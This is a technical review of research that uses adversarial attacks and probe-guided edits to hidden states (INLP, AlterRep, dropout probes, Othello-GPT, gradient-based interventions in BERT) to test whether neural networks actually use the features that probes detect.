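The classifier gave the target label to every altered image, but the decoder produced the target digit for only some of them. When the target was 4, most of the decoded images looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues concluded that the classifier was easier to fool than the generative model. They suggested that the classifier confidently labels vectors far from those it was trained on, and that the decoder cannot turn such vectors into plausible images.

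Another of their attacks, which used no classifier, shows that the classifier was at fault. Much like Sabour's attack, it moved z towards the average latent vector of real zeros. Almost every decoded image was then a zero, although the average change to the input had a smaller L2 norm (2.96 instead of 3.36). Changes of this size could therefore reach vectors that decode to zeros, but following the classifier's gradient often led elsewhere. On photographs of house numbers, they found no setting at which the classifier attack worked, while moving z towards the latent vector of one particular zero produced about 85 convincing zeros out of 100.

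This design can test whether the model uses what z encodes, because the decoder is part of the original model and responds to the edited vector. If the decoder draws the target digit, the attack has changed something the decoder relies on. If it doesn't, the decoder may still use the digit information in z, since the attack may have changed only the classifier's answer. Kos and colleagues also tried FGSM, but a longer search with a penalty on the size of the change worked much better.

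### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks work because networks rely on real patterns in the data that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. For example, if the average is 0.5 and the attacker can shift f by 0.8 in either direction, the worst-case average is −0.3, so the feature is useful but not robust.

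To test whether such features help on ordinary images, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to build training sets whose labels look wrong. They perturbed each image to make an ordinary network assign it to a new class, then labeled it with that class. In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they used the next class in the list, so every picture of a bird was labeled "cat". For CIFAR-10, they ran PGD for 100 steps with an L2 limit of 0.5, too small to change how the bird looked. They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels.

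| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet has nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects. The last row gives the clearest evidence of what the network learned from. A network that learned from visible shapes would have called birds cats and got nearly every test image wrong. The trained network got 43.7% right, against 10% for guessing, so it must have learned from what PGD had added.

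A second experiment removed these patterns from the data. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took a different, randomly chosen image and changed it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden state was nearly the same for both images. The changed image contained mainly what that network represents. A network trained in the ordinary way on the changed images reached 85.4% accuracy on unaltered test images and 48.2% under attack at an L2 limit of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for one trained on the original images. When they matched the hidden states of an ordinary network instead, accuracy under attack was 0.8%.

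These results are hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's view that boundaries tilt because of overfitting, since patterns that came only from overfitting would not help a new network classify new images. But a direction in which the data barely vary can still carry information about the label. Suppose two classes have their centres at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.001 in the second. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the score x₁ + 100x₂. It is right more than 99.9% of the time, but shifting x₂ by 0.11 cancels the average score of 11. A classifier that used only x₁ would be unaffected by this shift but right only 84% of the time.

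Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in tasks of this kind, adversarial training with an L2 limit learns the correct centres but overestimates the variances. The overestimate has the most effect where the true variance is small. In the example, it lowers the weight on x₂.

The relabelling experiment is better evidence that networks use these patterns than a successful attack alone, because the new networks classified ordinary images with their help. But it does not show what the patterns are or where a network encodes them. The random version is also harder to interpret than the other, because faint visible cues in the perturbations could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy, as Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Such cues cannot explain the result in the last row of the table, where the visible content of each image points to the wrong label. In *Learning from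 Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it also generalised to the original test set. Wallace therefore treats the relabelling result as one case of learning from errors.

### Adversarial examples without such patterns

The most direct objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that exploit quirks of a single network. The attack changes an image so that the chosen network gives the target label while ten other networks, trained from different random weights, still give the correct one. It does this by adding the ten networks' average loss on the correct label to the usual loss:

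L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, again using the next class in the list. The table gives the results for an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Succeeds on the attacked network | Succeeds on a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

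The two attacks fooled the original network about equally often, but a new network trained on Nakkiran's images learned almost nothing about the true classes. It learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, and it gave test images the shifted label 75.9% of the time, calling a bird a cat, for instance.

Nakkiran also made a task with no hidden patterns. Each image was all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but when a large network had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction for almost every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

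Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful patterns. Their main thesis required only that some come from such patterns, because fixing a network's quirks would then not get rid of the problem. They added that Nakkiran's results strengthened the link between transfer and learning. In their own experiments, the types of network that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. Nakkiran's examples fitted the same trend, since they did not transfer and networks learned nothing from them.

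The reply is fair, but researchers who use attacks to study a network can't tell from a success rate, even one of 99%, whether the attack found a pattern in the data or a quirk of the network. Trying the same perturbation on a newly trained network helps to distinguish the two. The equivalent test for a probe would be to train a second probe on the same hidden states and see whether the perturbation changes its answer too.

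### Hidden states after adversarial training

If ordinary networks rely on patterns that people cannot see, networks trained to resist small changes should have hidden states that are easier to interpret. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) tested this by using PGD to match hidden states, as Sabour's group had done with another optimiser. It compared the hidden state just before the class scores in ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the 50-layer network ResNet-50.

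When Engstrom and colleagues altered a source image to match a target image's hidden state in an ordinary network, the result usually still looked like the source, even with no limit on the change. With the adversarially trained network, it came to resemble the target. This also worked when the search started from random noise, and for target images from classes the network had never seen. When they did limit the change, they needed a limit far larger than the one used in training to get close to the target's hidden state in the adversarially trained network. The training had therefore changed more than the network's response to tiny perturbations.

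They also changed images to make a single coordinate of the hidden state as large as possible. In the adversarially trained network, a given coordinate produced the same recognisable pattern whatever the starting image, while the results from the ordinary network mostly looked meaningless.

By themselves, these experiments show how sensitive a hidden state is to the image, not whether the model uses that state. At this layer, use is easy to check because only a linear classifier follows, and its weights give the effect of each coordinate on each class score. Use is harder to check at a middle layer of a language model, because more nonlinear layers follow. BERT also had no adversarial training, so its hidden states may behave more like those of the ordinary ResNet-50, where a small change to the input could make the hidden state resemble that of almost any other image.

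### Superposition

Some researchers have built small networks in which they know every feature, unlike the networks in the experiments above, and predicted what an attack will do. Most of this work concerns superposition, in which a network represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a change in one feature affects the values the network computes for others.

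For example, a network with three classes and a two-dimensional hidden state might represent evidence for the classes along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and score each class by how far the hidden state extends in that class's direction. Evidence of 0.5, 0.4 and 0 gives the hidden state (0.5, 0.4) and scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.02, so the network correctly chooses class 1. Raising the evidence for class 3 to 0.1 changes the hidden state to (0.44, 0.48) and the scores to 0.44, 0.48 and 0.12. The network now chooses class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence and the evidence for class 2 hasn't changed. This attack would be impossible if the hidden state had three dimensions and the class directions were at right angles.

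*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more vulnerable as they packed in more features per dimension. It also cautioned that adversarial examples have compelling explanations that do not involve superposition. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks use more superposition when each feature is rarely present, so Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount by varying how often features appeared. Vulnerability to a one-step gradient attack rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so changing either vulnerability or superposition affected the other.

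Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, a photograph classifier, so they compared networks with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' hidden states more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the network's last stage, an unaltered image activated 126 of the autoencoder's directions on average, an FGSM image 128 and a PGD image 351. Gorton and Lewis interpret the increase under PGD as a sign that the attack exploits interference between features. The increase could also occur because PGD produces unusual hidden states, which an autoencoder trained on ordinary ones needs many directions to describe.

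Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attack itself. Their small networks add up the evidence for each class, pass it through a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than classes and choose the class with the highest score. If W is the matrix that produces the hidden state, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions for classes j and k, the L2 perturbation that most increases k's lead over j is proportional to

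Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random directions have a similarity of about 0. This agreement is unsurprising in a linear network, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so any gradient attack should come close to it.

Stevinson and colleagues also tested networks with as many dimensions as classes. These networks learned class directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When the researchers forced one class's direction to be at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. Attacks transferred to another network 5% of the time when the training data left the network free to arrange its features in any way, and 98% of the time when correlations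 in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

In vision transformers, the effect depended on how tightly the hidden layer compressed the classes. Stevinson and colleagues measured how much each attack changed the scores of the classes it did not target, and compared this with a prediction based only on the directions of the classes. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the last hidden layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version classified only 58.7% of images correctly, so the strongest result comes from a rather poor classifier. Strong weight decay, without any forced compression, also produced high correlations. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. In the small networks, this is good evidence about how the model uses its features, because the experimenters could rearrange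 the features and see the attacks change as a result.

### Predicting attacks on modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks trained on this task learn an algorithm that researchers understand unusually well. Such a network represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the result. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does this for several Fourier frequencies at once. At a frequency of 3, for instance, counting through all the numbers goes round the circle three times.

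*Attacking the Representation Manifold*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, used this knowledge to predict how attacks would work. A perturbation of the vectors that represent the two numbers can shift an angle or change a point's distance from the centre of its circle. In the clock example, a shift of more than 15° would bring the result closer to 3 than to 2. The paper predicted that efficient attacks would target the frequencies the network uses, and successful PGD perturbations were concentrated there. Attacks restricted to those frequencies performed about as well as unrestricted PGD, and attacks transferred better between networks that shared more frequencies. By the same reasoning, adversarial training should make a network more robust by spreading its computation over more frequencies.

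When researchers already know a network's algorithm, they can compare an attack with it, which makes the attack good evidence of what the network uses. Some of the agreement is automatic, though, because if the network's output does not depend on a frequency, the gradient of its loss in that direction is zero and PGD cannot raise the loss by moving that way. A probe's gradient may be nonzero in that direction even if the network does not use the frequency.

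## 2018 to 2022: editing language models' hidden states with the help of probes

Starting in 2018, researchers used probes to choose the direction in which to move a language model's hidden states. They cannot calculate this direction in advance because they do not understand how a language model matches verbs to subjects as well as they understand how a small network does modular addition.

### Correcting the subject's number

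Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, edited the hidden states of an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and carries two vectors from each word to the next, a hidden activation and a memory cell. They tested whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one when at least three words separated subject and verb.

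They began by training probes to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's vectors. In the upper layer, a probe of the hidden activation was 90% accurate on sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb and 62% accurate where it chose the wrong one. Part of this gap was already present at the subject, before any misleading noun, so they made their correction there:

1. Run the LSTM up to the subject and pause.
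2. Apply a probe to the hidden activation and the memory cell in each layer, and compute its error against the correct number.
3. Move each vector against the gradient of that error, by 0.5 times the gradient.
4. Run the LSTM on the rest of the sentence.

This method takes one step, like FGSM, but it follows the gradient itself instead of only its sign, so the size of the change depends on how wrong the probe is. Take the linear probe with weights (2, −1, 0.5) from the earlier examples. If it gives the correct number a probability of 0.8, the step adds (0.2, −0.1, 0.05) to the hidden state and the probability rises to 0.87. If it gives the correct number a probability of only 0.2, the step is four times as long and the probability rises to 0.67. The method therefore makes much larger changes to hidden states that record the number poorly than to those that record it well.

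After the edit, the LSTM chose the right verb in 85.4% of the original test sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of the nonsense versions, up from 70.7%. The first gain is only three sentences out of 41. The second is 18 out of 369, which is firmer evidence.

The edit had little effect on ordinary word prediction. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM had given "suggest" a slightly higher score than "suggests". The edit lowered the score for "suggest", apparently a log-probability, from −5.70 to −6.44. The score for "suggests" rose only from −5.75 to −5.69, and the scores for the words in between moved by less than 0.03. The correction also lasted, with probes becoming more accurate at later words, even on unedited parts of the LSTM.

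Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Their result supports this, but they did not compare the edit with a random change of the same size, and they only pushed the state towards the correct number. Pushing it towards the wrong number and checking whether the LSTM made more mistakes would have been a stronger test.

### Deleting a property with INLP

Other researchers deleted a property instead of correcting it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which needs no gradient with respect to the hidden state. It trains a linear classifier with weights w to predict the property, then removes the part of every hidden state h that lies along w:

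h′ = h − ((w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

For example, with w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), the score w·h is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25. The method subtracts 10/25 × (3, 4) from h, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The score is now zero, so the vector lies on the boundary between the classifier's two classes. No change with a smaller L2 norm would bring the score to zero, and a gradient attack with an L2 limit would move h along the same line.

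One deletion is rarely enough, because other directions often carry some of the same information. INLP trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always predicting the most common class. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so later rounds do not undo earlier deletions.

The method came out of work on fairness, and its first test was to remove gender from GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. Before the removal, a linear classifier could separate the most male-associated words from the most female-associated ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, linear classification accuracy had fallen to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so much of the gender information remained in a form that linear classifiers cannot detect.

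### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to test which properties BERT uses to predict words. Their method, amnesic probing, deletes a property from the hidden state and measures how much worse the predictions become. As a control, they deleted the same number of directions chosen at random. The table gives their results for the last layer at [MASK] positions, where BERT predicted 57% to 58% of words correctly before any deletion.

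| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 78.3% | 675 | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 84.4% | 240 | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Named entity | 90.7% | 95 | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| End of phrase | 83.2% | 52 | 57.3% | 56.2% |

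The clearest result is for the 12 parts of speech. Deleting 240 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by about two points, while deleting the directions that encode part of speech lowered it by nearly 24. The drop was largest for small grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

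We can learn almost nothing from the result for grammatical relations. INLP had in effect deleted the whole hidden state, which has only 768 numbers, and the random control did equally badly.

Across the six properties, with the words visible, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the damage caused by deletion. Six points are too few to estimate a correlation well, but they show that a researcher cannot assume the model relies most on the properties a probe predicts most accurately.

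INLP might also delete information that merely correlates with the target property. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model as an extra vector and retrained the final prediction step. Accuracy recovered for most properties, which suggests that INLP had removed little else. However, the label also gives BERT information about the hidden word that it previously had to predict, and the resulting gain in accuracy could hide other losses. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy at [MASK] rose to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%.

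Deleted information could also reappear in later layers. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, made new probes on the later layers only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. After deletion from the upper layers, the drop was 17 to 46 points. At [MASK] positions, the pattern was reversed. After deletion from layer 2, probes on the later layers never exceeded 42% accuracy.

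A deleted property can reappear because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can detect. Later layers are nonlinear and can recompute the property from what remains. A model that predicts words well after a deletion in an early layer may therefore have recomputed the property and still be using it.

Belinkov contrasts these findings with the LSTM experiment. The researchers who ran that experiment concluded that probes find features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues concluded that they often do not. These conclusions are compatible because they concern different models and properties, and because Elazar and colleagues also found several properties that BERT did seem to need.

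### Removing as little as possible

INLP deletes more than it has to. At each round it picks the direction that best predicts the property, which is generally not the direction whose removal does most to prevent prediction. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched for the most damaging deletion directly:

min over θ of max over P of the total of L(y, θ·Px)

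Here θ is a linear classifier trained to predict the property y, and P is a projection that deletes a fixed number of directions. The objective has the same form as Mądry's for adversarial training, except that one projection applies to every vector, whereas an attack computes a separate change for each input. The researcher also keeps the projection and discards the classifier, which is the reverse of adversarial training.

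R-LACE alternates between a gradient step that improves the classifier and one that changes the projection matrix P to make the classifier less accurate. The set of projection matrices is not convex, so R-LACE enlarges it to include weighted averages of projection matrices. After each update to P, it moves P to the nearest point in the enlarged set. This is PGD applied to a matrix instead of an image or a hidden state.

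On the GloVe vectors, R-LACE reduced a linear classifier to near-chance accuracy by deleting one direction, while INLP had not done so after deleting 20. Deleting fewer directions also preserved more of the other information in BERT's vectors for short biographies. A linear classifier could identify gender from these vectors with 99.3% accuracy. Deleting one direction with R-LACE lowered this to 52.5%, about the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession hardly changed, from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP had to delete about 100 directions to lower gender accuracy as far, and accuracy on professions fell to 71.9%.

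Neither method removes nonlinear information. After R-LACE, nonlinear classifiers still identified gender in the GloVe vectors more than 90% of the time.

Later methods simplified the deletion further. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the neighbouring words less. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula that prevents linear prediction of the deleted property while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses gradients again, so that the probe can be nonlinear. It minimises half the square of the probe's score. When the probe is linear, this reproduces INLP's formula with a suitable step size.

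### Pushing a state across the boundary

Deleting a property from a hidden state shows whether a model needs the property, but not whether it uses the property correctly. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues switched the property instead in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021). Their method, AlterRep, uses INLP's classifiers but reverses the part of the hidden state that INLP would delete.

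In the example with w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), the part of h along w is (1.2, 1.6) and the rest is (0.8, −0.6). INLP keeps only the rest. AlterRep then adds the reversed part, which gives (−0.4, −2.2), the mirror image of h, and changes the classifier's score from 10 to −10. A multiplier scales the reversed part. The main AlterRep experiments used a multiplier of 4, which would give (−4, −7) and a score of −40 in this example, and applied the edit for eight classifiers at once.

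Their test sentences were of this kind:

"The skater the officers love [MASK] happy."

The verb's subject is "skater", so it should be "is". A model that wrongly placed the verb inside the relative clause "the officers love" would make it agree with "officers" and choose "are". Editing the state at [MASK] to encode "inside the clause" should therefore cause more errors, and editing it to encode "outside the clause" should cause fewer.

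In the 12-layer base version of BERT, the average probability of the wrong verb was 8% before any edit. Encoding "inside" at layer 7 raised it by 14 percentage points. Encoding "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, but the probability was already low. Among sentences that BERT originally got wrong, encoding "outside" lowered the probability by as much as 16 points.

Several controls make this better evidence than a drop in accuracy alone. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the classifiers on past-tense sentences, whose verbs do not show number, so the edit was unlikely to change number directly. The edit had no significant effect on sentences without a relative clause, or on those where both nouns had the same number. Edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. In the smallest versions of BERT, though, random edits had larger effects, and in the two-layer version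 the targeted edit did no better than a random one.

The predicted effects appeared only in the middle layers, although probes could read clause boundaries accurately from every layer. Probe accuracy alone would have given no reason to single out the middle layers.

Ravfogel and colleagues called gradient-based edits "expressive and powerful, but less controllable". This criticism applies most to nonlinear probes, whose gradient changes direction from point to point. With one linear probe, following the gradient and using AlterRep both move the hidden state along the probe's weight vector w, and differ only in how far they move it. Ravfogel and colleagues also conceded that BERT's later layers are nonlinear, so a failed linear edit is weak evidence that the model does not use a property.

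### Searching for a different parse

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used gradients because they wanted to change something more complex than a two-way label. Their probes predicted a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. A depth probe predicts how many links separate a word from the top of the tree, and a distance probe predicts how many links separate two words. The researchers trained linear versions of both probes, and also two- and three-layer neural networks for distance.

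To edit a sentence, they chose a parse tree and ran gradient descent on the hidden states, with the probe's weights fixed, until the probe's loss had not improved for 5,000 steps. They then passed the edited states to the remaining layers. Each sentence had two grammatical readings:

- "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling." If the woman saw both of them, the missing word is "were". If "the dog" begins a new clause, it is "was".
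- "When the dog scratched the vet [MASK] ran." If the dog scratched the vet, the second clause needs a subject, such as "she". If the vet is the one who ran, an adverb such as "immediately" fits.

They tested 243 sentences of the first type and 60 of the second on the large version of BERT. Edits made with the three-layer distance probe had the predicted effects. Editing towards the plural parse raised the probability of plural verbs, and at layers 4 to 21 it did so more than editing towards the singular parse. In the sentences about the vet, editing towards the matching parse at layers 5 to 19 favoured adverbs. Edits made with the linear distance probe had the same effects, but weaker. The depth probe predicted depth well, but edits made with it had no consistent effect.

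Tucker and colleagues also tested a BERT model further trained to answer questions, with prompts such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" No probe had a consistent effect on this model, and the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of parse. They took this as a sign that the model might not use syntax, but acknowledged that it was not proof.

They distinguished their technique from adversarial attacks on images in three ways. Attacks on images are meant to make the model wrong through changes that people cannot see, whereas their edits were meant to change both the probe's answer and the model's. Attacks also push the model towards an incorrect class, but both of their parses were valid. Finally, an edit that changed only the probe's answer would still be informative, because it would show that the probe and the model relied on different things.

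These differences are in purpose and test design, but the calculation is the same as in a targeted attack on the probe. Tucker and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change; researchers added one in 2023, when they applied FGSM and PGD to probes. Nothing in the search prevents it from finding a state that merely fools the probe, as happened with the classifier of Kos, Fischer and Song. Comparing the two parses is a better safeguard. Both edits come from the same search on the same sentence, so general damage to the hidden state should not consistently favour "were" after one edit and "was" after the other.

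### Redundant copies and dropout probes

That safeguard doesn't help with a null result, such as the one for the question-answering model. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) proposed that the earlier edits had changed the wrong copy of the information. Suppose a hidden state stores grammatical number twice, as (1, 1) for singular and (−1, −1) for plural. A probe with weights (0, 2) classifies perfectly while ignoring the first coordinate. Its gradient for that coordinate is zero, so an edit towards plural produces something like (1, −1). If the model's later layers read only the first coordinate, the model's output stays singular.

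To look for such copies in BERT, they split each 768-number vector in half and estimated how much information each half carried about a word's depth. The halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), and the whole vector carried 2.7. If the halves had not overlapped, the whole vector would have carried 4.8 nats, so most of the information was in both.

To address this, they trained the probe with dropout, which sets a random share of its inputs to zero at each training step. Because any one coordinate may be missing, the probe learns to use all the informative ones. In the example, its weights would be close to (1, 1), and the edit would change both copies. They turned dropout off when making the edits.

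With dropout, the depth probe had a clear effect on BERT's word predictions for the first time. Edits also changed a question-answering model's answers on all three sets of sentences that Tucker and colleagues tried, with the largest effect on prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" This model was smaller than the one from 2021, but ordinary probes again had small or noisy effects on it, so the stronger effects seem to come from the new probes. Dropout made the probes worse at predicting parse trees, so the most accurate probe is not always the best for making edits.

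They also edited the question-answering model's states towards the correct parse of sentences such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green." The model then answered more questions correctly. Performance fell again when they combined the most dropout with the longest searches, perhaps because the edited states no longer resembled those the model normally produces.

Two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another never shifted by more than one percentage point. Tucker and colleagues took this as a sign that the models might not use syntax. But in the main test both models gave the same answer to every prompt, edited or not, so there was little behaviour for an edit to change.

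Dropout probes reduce the risk of missing a property that the model uses, but they increase the risk of side effects. A probe that draws on every informative coordinate also draws on those that only correlate with syntax, so an edit will change them too. Later studies measured these side effects directly for several kinds of intervention.

### Othello-GPT

In a board game, a researcher can work out exactly what a model should output after an edit, which is rarely possible in language. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, on 20 million random games of Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap and flip at least one opposing disc. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", and never a board.

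The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate on ordinary test games was still 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then used probes to predict from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Two-layer probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but about 26% of the time on an untrained network. The board could therefore be decoded from the hidden states, though apparently not linearly.

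To test whether the network used it, Li and colleagues picked one square and changed its contents according to the probe, for instance from white to black. They took several gradient steps on the hidden state h at the latest move:

h′ = h − α · (gradient of the probe's loss for the new board)

The researchers repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen one to the last. Editing only one layer would not have been enough, because later layers also use the hidden states of earlier moves, which still encode the old board.

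The rules of Othello give the exact set of legal moves for the new board. If there are N of them, one can compare them with the network's N most probable moves and count both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reported this count for 1,000 positions, together with results for a simpler edit of their own:

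| Edit | Average errors, flipping a disc | Average errors, erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient steps on the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The two lists are equally long, so each illegal move the network includes means it missed a legal one, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the network got the whole list right in at least 94% of positions. Gradient edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. General damage to the hidden state could hardly produce the right list so often, so these results are some of the best evidence from the period that a network uses the information a probe reads.

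Nanda and colleagues also found that Othello-GPT does represent the board linearly. It encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Suppose the value along one direction is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then has the value +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no threshold along that direction can separate black from white. Their linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, higher than the nonlinear probes had achieved for colours.

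One can then edit the network's representation of the board by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the hidden state at each layer, without any search. The nonlinear probe's gradient had produced an effective edit even though the probe misrepresented how the network stored the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

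Othello-GPT probably doesn't rely only on its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the first where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has a shortcut for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked in 1,000 such positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use the representation even where it may not need all of it.

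## 2023: FGSM and PGD applied to probes in BERT and RoBERTa

Earlier edits to BERT's parse trees and Othello-GPT's boards followed a probe's gradient, with no fixed limit on how far the hidden state could move. Davies and colleagues added a limit and used FGSM and PGD to make their edits. They call this technique gradient-based intervention (GBI) and developed it for CALM (Competence-based Analysis of Language Models), a framework for measuring whether a language model performs a task for the right reasons. The work was posted in 2023, and a revised version was presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024.

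### Competence and causes

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, which distraction or lack of interest can impair. Prompting a language model measures only its performance on the prompts used. CALM is meant to measure competence, defined in causal terms.

For each task, the researcher sorts properties of the text into two groups. Causal properties determine the right answer, and environmental properties may be present but should not affect it. When a model chooses between "crosses" and "cross" after "the chicken", the subject's number is causal. A phrase inserted after the subject, such as "a genus of apes" after "orangutans", is environmental. A competent model's answer depends only on its encoding of the causal properties.

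An environmental property can still correlate with the right answer in the training data, and a model that relies on it will do well until the correlation stops holding. Davies and colleagues suspect that BERT relies on such a property, because earlier researchers found that its accuracy dropped sharply when they changed "an apple is a [MASK]" to "apples are [MASK]s".

The researcher writes the task's causal structure as a graph G, which predicts how a competent model would respond to each intervention. The competence of a model M is its average agreement with G:

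C = average over x and z of S( M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)) )

Here x is an input, z is a setting of one or more properties, and S measures how similar two answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a task has several valid graphs, the highest score counts.

CALM adapts this formula from interchange intervention accuracy, in which the researcher replaces part of one sentence's hidden state with the same part from another sentence. This swap only requires knowing where the model encodes a property. CALM sets the property to a value directly, even in combinations that occur in no real sentence, so the researcher also needs a way to change the encoding.

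### The procedure and the two update rules

A gradient-based intervention has five steps:

1. Run the language model on a text up to layer l and save the hidden state h of one or more tokens.
2. Train a probe g to predict the property Z from such states.
3. Choose a new value z′ and attack the probe to find a state h′ that it classifies as z′, with no coordinate more than ε from its value in h.
4. Replace h with h′ and run the remaining layers.
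5. Compare the model's word predictions with those it made from h.

The design follows Kos and colleagues' classifier attack on an image autoencoder, with the language model's later layers in place of the decoder.

With L(g, h, z′) as the probe's loss for the target value, FGSM makes the edit in one step:

h′ = h − ε · sign(∇ₕL(g, h, z′))

PGD starts from h₀ = h and repeats a smaller step, clipping every coordinate back to within ε of its original value:

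hₜ₊₁ = Π( hₜ − α · sign(∇ₕL(g, hₜ, z′)) )

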